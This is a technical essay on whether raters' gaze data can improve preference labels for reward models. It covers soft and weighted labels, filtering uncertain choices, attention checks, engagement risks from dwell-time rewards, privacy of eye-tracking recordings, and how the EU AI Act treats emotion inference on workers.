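An ordinary preference label tells the reward model that the chosen output is better, with no room for doubt. A soft label gives a probability $p$ instead. If $D$ is the chosen output's reward score minus the other's, the loss is

$$L(D) = -p \log \sigma(D) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(D))$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(D) - p$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals $p$, at $D = \log(p/(1-p))$. This value of $D$ is 2.20 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.41 for $p = 0.6$. With an ordinary label, $p$ is 1 and the loss has no minimum, so if the model can memorise the pair, training will keep widening the gap between the two scores. If gaze showed that a rater had hesitated, a soft label of 0.6 would keep the gap small.

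The easiest source of $p$ is the share of raters who picked each output. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits reward models to these shares, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters on them. If nine of ten raters pick A, one soft label of 0.9 for A has the same effect as the ten separate labels, except for its total weight.

Getting $p$ from one rater's gaze is harder. A detector trained on stated confidence predicts whether the rater would say they felt sure, not whether they would choose the same output again. A developer needs repeated choices to convert one into the other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports repeated choices alongside stated strength of preference. Ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They picked the same side in 34 of the 46 comparisons they had first marked "much better" (73.9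 per cent) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6 per cent).

Suppose everyone in a group picks the output they generally favour with the same probability $p$ each time. They then repeat a choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so the two repeat rates imply that $p$ is 0.85 for "much better" and 0.71 for "slightly better". The target gaps would be 1.70 and 0.88, respectively. These figures are rough because the two repeat rates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors.

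Soft labels can also count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose 90 of 100 raters pick A, and the developer gives every label a $p$ of 0.9. The average target for A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the scores end up 1.52 apart instead of 2.20, even though the ten labels for B already reflected the uncertainty. A reward model that generalises across similar pairs can learn much of this uncertainty from ordinary labels, so soft labels make most sense when a model is likely to memorise individual labels.

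### Weighted labels

A weighted loss, $-w \log \sigma(D)$, avoids this problem. The weight $w$ changes how much each label affects training, but not which output the label marks as preferred. If the weights are unrelated to which output a rater picked, the model still learns the 90 to 10 split. If the ten raters who picked B hesitated and their labels got half the weight, the model would learn a split of about 95 to 5.

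Developers can also get weights without studying raters. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a small language model to label new pairs and weights each label by that model's confidence. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several other ways to handle bad labels in DPO, including cDPO, which softens every label according to an estimated error rate, and rDPO, which reweights the loss to cancel the expected effect of the errors.

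*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training on raters' stated preference strengths, using three base models and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The "scaled" method uses a weighted loss, and the margin method is the one Meta used for Llama 2. The table shows average scores on RewardBench.

| Dataset and base model | Soft labels | Scaled | Margin | Learned cut-offs |
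|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 72.2% | 75.7% | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 69.4% | 80.0% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7% | 78.1% | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 69.9% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.0% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 76.4% |

Soft labels came last of the four methods in four of the six rows. The results vary so much between base models that I wouldn't read much into any one row, but they give little reason to expect a large benefit from soft labels. The comparison also had no reward model trained on ordinary labels, so it can't show whether soft labels helped at all.

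The last column shows Afsharrad and colleagues' own method, which treats the ratings as ordered levels and learns the cut-offs between them. For example, suppose "slightly better" starts at 0.5 and "much better" at 2. If the score gap is 1, the chance of "slightly better" is $\sigma(2-1) - \sigma(0.5-1)$, or 35 per cent, and the chance of "much better" is $1 - \sigma(2-1)$, or 27 per cent. A developer could sort labels into levels by gaze transitions and learn the cut-offs in the same way. The developer would not have to guess $p$, but would still be assuming that more switching means a weaker preference.

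### Filtering out uncertain choices

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, of which 450 are confident choices and 550 are uncertain, the proportions in the image study. The study reports that its gaze detector was right 66 per cent of the time overall, and this example assumes the same accuracy for both kinds of choice. If the developer keeps only the choices marked as confident, 297 confident and 187 uncertain ones remain. The confident share rises from 45 to 61 per cent, but the developer loses 52 per cent of the data.

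A label is accurate here if it matches the output the rater would pick most often when asked repeatedly. If confident choices were 85 per cent accurate and uncertain ones 65 per cent (invented figures), filtering would raise overall accuracy from 74 to about 77 per cent. The discarded labels would be 71 per cent accurate, nearly as good as the ones the developer keeps.

Losing half the data outweighs this improvement. If all the labels were votes on the same question, correct votes would outnumber wrong ones by 480 before filtering (about 17 standard deviations) and by 264 after (about 14). The developer would have to collect about 1,460 comparisons before filtering to break even.

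Weighting uses the same signal but keeps every label. In this example, a label that the detector marks as uncertain should get about three quarters of the weight of one it marks as confident. This would help as much as collecting 5 per cent more comparisons. The table also shows the calculation for response time, which was 58 per cent accurate in the image study, and for asking raters directly.

| Source of information about confidence | Right about confidence | Labels kept by a filter | Accuracy of those labels | Weighting is worth |
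|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 58% | 492 | 76% | 1% more comparisons |
| Gaze transitions | 66% | 484 | 77% | 5% more comparisons |
| Asking the rater | 100% | 450 | 85% | about 60% more comparisons |

Asking the rater is 100 per cent accurate by definition, because the detector's target is the rater's own answer. The last column also depends heavily on the invented accuracies. If uncertain choices are 71 per cent accurate, as the repeat rates for "slightly better" suggest, asking is worth as much as collecting about 30 per cent more comparisons, and gaze about 3 per cent more.

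Reward models may also tolerate a fair number of bad labels. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels in their training data with random ones, their method scored as well on RewardBench as it had with the original labels. If that holds elsewhere, even a perfect filter could improve the results only a little.

### Losing the near ties

A more basic objection to filtering is that raters often hesitate because two outputs really are about equally good, and a reward model needs to learn that too. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick A and 40 pick B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Half of those who picked A feel confident, but only 30 per cent of those who picked B do. If the developer keeps only the confident choices, 30 labels for A and 12 for B remain. This is a split of 71 to 29, which raises the score gap to 0.92.

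With the 66 per cent detector, about 30 labels for A and 17 for B would remain, a gap of 0.54. A better detector would therefore exaggerate the difference more. In RLHF, the language model would get too much reward for a small improvement. Weighting has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Sending doubtful comparisons to a second rater keeps near ties in the data. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the detector marks 516 as uncertain, and 70 per cent of those are uncertain, compared with 55 per cent of a random sample. A second opinion on these pairs would let the model learn where raters disagree.

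Some developers of preference datasets already filter by the stated strength of each preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* keeps only the 291 clear preferences from 821 usable judgements to train and test its reward model. The model predicts 72.8 per cent of them correctly, but this figure does not measure its accuracy on the other two thirds of the judgements.

Removing raters can change the data even more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The remaining labels may well be better, but with a change this large, a developer who removes raters because of their eye movements would need independent evidence that the remaining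 raters are more reliable.

### Checking that raters read the answers

Inattentive raters are common enough that dataset builders work hard to catch them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excludes 151 of 972 judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes Community Alignment, a large multilingual preference dataset, reports much stricter controls. Attention tests made up 9.4 per cent of the tasks during training. Raters worked in groups of 500, and each group had to pass at least 85 per cent of its tests before the main collection could begin. The researchers also asked raters to explain 28 per cent of their later choices in writing, and removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed the quality checks.

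Attention tests use up tasks and show only whether a rater was paying attention at that moment. Gaze tracking could check attention during every comparison without adding tasks, and a webcam may be precise enough for that.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* used webcam gaze in deciding which workers to exclude. Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below a minimum for gaze on the answers or for the share of the text they viewed. If the 24 workers eventually removed were all among those 39, the study kept 15 workers whom gaze had flagged. Because webcam gaze tracking is inaccurate, it seems better suited to choosing whose work to inspect than to rejecting work automatically.

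It also matters how much reading a developer demands. de Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen so that 300 raters had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. They excluded the 1.9 per cent of comparisons in which a rater uncovered less than a tenth of the words. In the rest, raters read about 58 per cent of the words when they agreed with each other and 57 per cent when they disagreed, and the difference wasn't significant. (Nobody would be expected to reach 100 per cent, since people pass over words like "the".)

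Judging by agreement, labels were no less reliable when raters read less. Raters mostly skipped the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the rejected ones, so keeping only labels from raters who read everything would remove some of the clearest preferences. A more sensible rule would require raters to read the beginning of both answers.

Preference labels also can't reflect a false claim at the end of an answer if no rater reads that far. A developer could use reading records to find passages that nobody read and ask someone to check them separately. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, which wouldn't require any tracking.

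### Switching and agreement in text comparisons

The same dataset provides a rare test of whether switching is related to agreement between raters, which developers care about more than stated confidence. About 18 per cent of raters looped back and forth between the two answers, and looping was more common among raters who disagreed with each other (p = 0.002). This fits the image study, where people switched more when they were unsure.

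Rereading was more common among raters who agreed (p = 0.001). A rater who returns once to the answer they prefer may be confirming a choice, while one who goes back and forth repeatedly may be stuck. A detector that counted every return as doubt would treat both cases the same. Raters reread similar pairs about as often as dissimilar ones, so similarity between the answers doesn't seem to explain rereading.

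The differences are small. Raters made an average of 2.56 moves between the prompt and the answers when they disagreed and 2.42 when they agreed. The standard deviation was 0.97, so the averages differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. If the number of moves were normally distributed, a random disagreeing rater would make more moves than a random agreeing one only 54 per cent of the time.

### Cheaper ways to the same information

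Kaufmann and colleagues tested three alternatives to gaze as signals of preference strength, all on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Four raters judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or clear. The researchers trained reward models to rank comparisons by strength, using a different signal each time, and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

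Using agreement among the four raters raised accuracy by 3.0 points over a model trained on choices alone, and matched that model's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Stated preference strength added 0.6 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.414). Response time did poorly, possibly because raters also had to explain and categorise their choices before they finished.

The result for stated strength weakens the case for using gaze, because a detector trained to imitate raters' statements can hardly be more useful than the statements themselves. Random strength rankings also beat the ordinary model on MultiPref's test set, though not on RewardBench 2, so tests of gaze weights need the shuffled-gaze control described earlier.

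Agreement between raters is expensive to measure if a developer has to buy the extra labels. Four raters per pair cost four times as much as one, and using 30 per cent fewer pairs doesn't come close to offsetting the extra cost. But many datasets already have several raters per pair, so measuring agreement in them costs nothing extra. Even one additional rater also provides a new preference label, which gaze never does.

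A reward model's scores can also help pick out doubtful pairs. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on people's ordinary conversations with chatbots. When the researchers kept only the half of its predictions with the larger score gaps, accuracy on a standard benchmark reached 87 per cent. A developer could send the pairs with small gaps to more raters. The gaps don't show whether a particular rater was careless, but checking them takes almost no extra effort.

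Scrolling logs are the obvious alternative to gaze for checking whether raters read the answers. If the last paragraph never appeared on the screen, a log shows with certainty that the rater didn't read it. Gaze adds something mainly when both answers fit on the screen without scrolling. Blurring the text and tracking the mouse, as de Langis and colleagues did, also covers those cases but makes reading less natural. In a pilot survey of 68 people, 20 commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, and seven complained, mostly that it slowed them down.

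### Equipment and calibration

Papadopoulos and colleagues used a laboratory tracker mounted on a 24-inch monitor. Each participant looked at nine targets to calibrate the tracker, then at seven more before each half of the session to check its accuracy. The error was more than 1 degree in 17 per cent of these checks. Participants had to come to the laboratory and received $20 for 60 comparisons, or about 33 cents each. The crowdworkers in de Langis and colleagues' study worked from home and received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or about 30 cents per comparison.

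If weighting labels by gaze helps as much as collecting 5 per cent more comparisons, it saves about 1.5 cents on a 30-cent comparison. A $5,000 tracker (an assumed price) would then pay for itself only after more than 330,000 comparisons, before counting staff or calibration time. If expert raters cost $30 per comparison, the saving would be $1.50, and the tracker would pay for itself after about 3,300 comparisons.

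Webcams avoid the equipment cost, but they still need calibration. The crowdworkers who talked to chatbots had to repeat it at the start of each session, although they could then do several topics in a row. A minimum accuracy like the one they had to meet would also exclude some raters because of their camera or lighting. A shorter calibration might be enough for a reading check that only needs to tell left from right.

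### How much human comparison remains

These uses of gaze matter only if developers still use human comparisons. Leading companies rarely publish how many they buy, so the share of training that depends on them in 2026 is not publicly known. Developers can now instead use AI models to label pairs, or programs to check mathematical answers or run tests on code. *WildReward* shows that reward models can also learn from ordinary conversations.

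Human comparisons are hardest to replace when the question is what a particular person likes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users compared two answers to their own questions, one written with access to personal information from their earlier chats and one without. An AI judge predicted their clear preferences 59.6 per cent of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8 per cent. They favoured the personalised answers much more often than the users did. The model trained on the users' own judgements reached 72.8 per cent, despite the small dataset.

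Gaze may be most useful for small datasets of this kind. Developers can also use human comparisons to test an AI judge, and a few hundred careless labels would do more damage there than among a million training pairs. Using gaze to check that each rater read both answers could therefore be worthwhile. Weighting would still add little, since 5 per cent more data would mean only about 15 extra judgements in a set of 291.

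Long agent outputs are much less suitable. An AI agent may work for hours and produce a record of its actions, changes to dozens of files and a report. In de Langis and colleagues' study, a prompt and two answers averaged 356 words, and raters spent roughly a third of a second on each word of the answers. At that pace, reading two 10,000-word records would take nearly two hours. Raters would have to skim, run the software or rely on the agents' own summaries, and most of the evidence for their choice would never appear side by side on the screen.

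Gaze could still show which parts of a record a rater inspected, but so could a log of the files they opened. Raters could compare two short summaries more easily, but their preference label would then apply to the summaries rather than the work. When agents produce something people can see at a glance, such as a web page or a chart, raters can compare the finished results side by side, and gaze transitions would mean much the same as they do for images.

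## Risks of rewarding attention and of tracking raters' eyes

Weighting and filtering require a preference label. A developer could instead train a reward model to predict dwell time, which would let it learn from people who never state a preference. This model would probably reward outputs for holding attention as well as for being good. Tracking raters' eyes also carries risks however the developer uses the data, because gaze recordings can reveal private traits and European law may forbid inferring some of them.

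### Training on dwell time

The worry is that a reward model trained on dwell time will reward outputs that people look at longer for reasons other than liking them. A language model trained to score well on that reward model would then produce outputs that hold people's attention at the expense of what they want.

The first premise is clearly true of text, since long answers and difficult words take longer to read whether or not the rater likes them. The evidence on eye-catching content is weaker. In the Midjourney study, people looked first at futuristic images more often than at ordinary ones, but a first look isn't necessarily a long one, and people comparing packing solutions didn't reliably look longer at the more complex one.

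A reward model learns whatever predicts its target, so one trained on total dwell time would easily learn to favour longer responses, which take more time to read. Rewarding dwell time per word instead would favour words that are slow to read.

The third premise is the uncertain one, because the outputs that hold people's attention could also be the ones they want. The best evidence comes from recommender systems, which have rewarded attention for years.

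### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. In 2023 the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February of that year, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

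| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Stated value, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Stated value, political tweets | −0.18 |

Earlier randomised experiments at Twitter found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. In the audit, however, people valued the algorithm's tweets only slightly more overall than the most recent ones, and they valued its political tweets less. Together, these results show that engagement can rise while stated value barely changes, and that the gap is widest for content that makes people angry.

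Lingering was only one of ten behaviours in the algorithm, so the audit can't isolate the effect of dwell time. Political tweets also provoke people more than most chatbot answers do, so a dwell-time reward for chatbots might produce padding rather than anger.

Stated preferences also had problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated value and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A reward model trained on labels could similarly learn to favour outputs that agree with raters' views, whether or not it also uses gaze data.

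*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) used viewing times below a user's own average to identify videos that the user clicked on but merely tolerated. In an online test with 80,000 users per group, separating these videos from the ones people liked made users more likely to return, while total dwell time fell. Dwell time was therefore useful for spotting dissatisfaction, even though increasing it was a poor goal. However, returning to a platform is also a form of engagement, so this test is a less direct measure of what people want than asking them.

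### If gaze only weights the labels

A developer can reply that none of this applies when gaze only decides how much each stated label counts. This is mostly right, because the label still determines which output the reward model should prefer. But the weights can introduce a bias of their own if they are larger when one kind of output wins. Suppose a share $p$ of raters pick output A, and labels for A and B get average weights of $w_A$ and $w_B$. The weighted loss is lowest at a score gap of

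$$D = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

The second term is the bias. If raters split evenly between a startling bakery name and a plain one, but labels for the startling name get 1.5 times the weight because raters looked at it longer, the gap becomes 0.41. The reward model then predicts that 60 per cent of raters prefer the startling name. Keeping every weight between 0.5 and 1 limits the bias to 0.69. A filter has no such limit, since it can remove nearly all the labels for one side.

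Weights based on gaze transitions are safer than weights based on dwell time, because a shift between two outputs doesn't favour either one. They can still bias the result if raters who choose one kind of output hesitate more. A correction based on the attentional drift diffusion model would have the opposite effect to dwell-time weights, giving a label less weight when the rater looked longer at the chosen output.

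A reward model can also use gaze as an input for predicting stated labels, which doesn't seem to make outputs longer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, the language models' average answer length fell from 228.6 before DPO to 203.5 after training on labels predicted from gaze without mouse data. Training on the workers' own labels shortened answers almost as much, to 208.8, so the shortening probably came from the workers' preferences rather than their gaze.

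Developers of preference datasets have an advantage over social media companies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop with 18 participants from platforms and research institutions, lists data quantity and quality as barriers to using signals other than engagement. A preference dataset already consists of stated preferences, so its developer gains little by replacing them with dwell time.

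### Raters who know about the tracking

People change a tracked behaviour when it affects what they get. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment in which some users had an incentive to shape their future recommendations. Of these users, 20 per cent averaged less than 10 seconds per item, compared with 11 per cent of the control group (p = 0.004). The share who averaged more than 90 seconds hardly differed (10 and 12 per cent). Users with the incentive seem to have moved on faster from some items rather than spending longer on others.

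That experiment measured time spent on content, not eye movements, and raters have a different incentive, which is to get paid and keep their access to work. Still, people largely control where they look. A rater who knows that a check requires some gaze on both outputs can rest their eyes on one for a few seconds while thinking about something else. A check on hesitation could do more harm. If raters learned that frequent switching lowers the value of their labels, they could look at each output once and then choose, which would make them look more confident even though they had compared the outputs less carefully.

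Neither the image study nor the webcam study had a group of raters without tracking, so neither can show whether tracking changed people's behaviour. A developer could test this by giving the same pairs to two randomly assigned groups, telling only one group that gaze affects quality scores, and comparing their response times and how often they repeat their choices. To detect faked reading, the developer could check how often raters who pass the gaze check fail a question about the text.

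### What a gaze recording can reveal

The survey *Automatic Gaze Analysis* (2021) reports that eye-tracking data may contain information about a person's identity, age, gender, ethnicity, personality, emotional state, intoxication, skills, and physical and mental health. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) cites work linking eye movements to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases. *Eye-2-I* (2015) claims to infer eight demographic traits, three personality types and 26 topics of interest from people's gaze as they watch videos.

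These lists give little indication of how often an algorithm would be right about one rater, because many of the findings are average differences between groups. For example, *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021) reports that people on the autism spectrum generally look less at faces, and that depressed people look at positive images for less time. As with the dwell times for AI images, a difference that is consistent on average can be nearly useless for judging a single case.

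What the person is looking at also matters, because most of the trait inferences in that paper need both the gaze record and the images. Researchers estimated body mass index from gaze at pictures of food, and race from which faces people tended to look at. Gaze at two answers about naming a bakery would reveal much less. But an image preference dataset may include both people and food, and it stores the images alongside the gaze, as these inferences require.

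A person can be identified from raw eye movements alone, so removing names from a dataset may not keep people anonymous if someone has another recording of them. *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who matches a person's eye movements on a laptop to those recorded in their car, then follows them using the car's GPS. The paper tests linkage across three eye trackers of varying quality and calls the practical risk underexplored. People are probably far easier to identify from a laboratory recording with 250 positions a second than from a webcam recording with ten.

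Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that companies could predict people's preferences from gaze without their knowledge in order to manipulate them, and write that such uses would require explicit consent and disclosure. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* warns that its results might encourage companies to track users' eye or mouse movements without consent. Mouse tracking seems the more immediate concern, because browsers ask for permission before a website can use a webcam but not before it records mouse movement, and in that study the mouse predicted preferences at least as well as gaze did.

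### European law

Gaze recordings that a company can link to a rater are personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers them. Researchers can identify people from raw eye movements, so the recordings might also get the extra protection the GDPR gives biometric data, but only if the company uses them to identify someone. If a company infers a disorder from a rater's gaze, the stricter rules for health data should apply. It is less clear whether those rules apply to a recording that could reveal a disorder but hasn't been analysed for one.

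The EU's AI Act goes further for workers. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Better training data is neither, and the article contains no exception for workers who consent. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interprets most of the conditions broadly:

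- Biometric data includes behaviour such as eye tracking, and doesn't have to identify anyone.
- The workplace can be virtual, and the worker can be a contractor or self-employed, so crowdworkers are probably covered.
- Using a system counts, as well as selling it.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary, sees little room for debate about the last two points. The harder question is whether confidence or preference counts as an emotion. The Act's list of examples includes satisfaction and amusement but neither confidence nor preference, and the Commission says that the list isn't complete. Its own examples suggest where different uses of gaze would fall:

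| What the system infers about a rater | Closest example in the guidelines | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Whether their eyes reached both answers | Tracking gaze in an online exam to detect forbidden material: allowed | Probably allowed |
| Whether they are bored or interested | Measuring employees' boredom or students' interest and attention: banned | Probably banned |
| How sure they are of a choice | None | Unsettled |
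| Which output they prefer | None | Unsettled |

The ban may not cover confidence, which is a judgement about one's own answer and not obviously a feeling. But the Commission includes interest and attention, which aren't emotions in the everyday sense either. Predicting preference could also fall under the ban. The article mentions only emotions, but the guidelines extend it to intentions, and a system that predicts which key a rater is about to press could be said to infer an intention.

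Even a reading check could be a banned practice if the developer uses it to measure attention rather than where raters looked. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives as an example of a banned practice a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers, and so includes people at work.

The Act excludes AI systems built solely for scientific research, which should cover university experiments, although data protection law still applies to them. It also excludes research and testing on a system before its release. This second exclusion may not cover a company that infers its hired raters' confidence, even if the raters are helping to develop an unreleased chatbot. The system that infers their confidence is separate from the chatbot, and a company that runs it routinely has arguably already put it into service for its own use.

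The guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for staff training alone, provided the results don't reach human resources or affect the working relationship. A developer who used gaze to weight labels, but never to judge or pay raters, could argue for similar treatment. However, the exception doesn't mention data quality, so relying on it would be risky.

These interpretations aren't final. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say. National laws can protect workers further, and a directive on platform work, which applies from December 2026, may add limits for crowdworkers. The ban doesn't cover chatbot users who aren't at work, but the Act classes emotion recognition systems used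 on them as high-risk.

### Keeping less of the recording

*EyeSpy* (2026) describes two established ways to protect gaze data, restricting access and adding noise. Restricting access isn't always enough. Some virtual reality headsets save computing power by drawing sharply only where the wearer is looking, and the paper shows that an attacker can infer gaze from the headset's rendering performance. This leak doesn't affect raters working at an ordinary screen.

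The simplest way to protect raters is to process their gaze data on their own computers and send only a summary. Recording gaze 250 times a second produces 2,750 positions in an 11-second comparison, but weighting a label requires only the number of gaze transitions, and checking whether the rater read the outputs requires only a yes or no for each. It would be much harder to identify a rater or infer an illness from these summaries. Local processing wouldn't settle whether the system infers emotions under the AI Act, because that doesn't depend on where the system runs.

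Differential privacy adds enough randomness to a reported number to limit what anyone can learn from it, which works better for averages than for single labels. If a developer caps the number of transitions at 10 and uses a common privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 1$), the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 transitions to each report. At the rates in the image study, high- and low-confidence choices differ by less than one transition in an 11-second comparison, so the noise would make the count useless for weighting a single label. An average over 10,000 reports would still be accurate to about 0.14 transitions. However, the protection weakens as each rater sends more reports.

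Developers who collect only summaries must also choose their measures in advance. If the software sends only total dwell time and deletes the recording, developers can't later exclude the final second of looking, which may only reflect a choice the rater has already made. The software could send dwell time both with and without that second, which would reveal little more about the rater.
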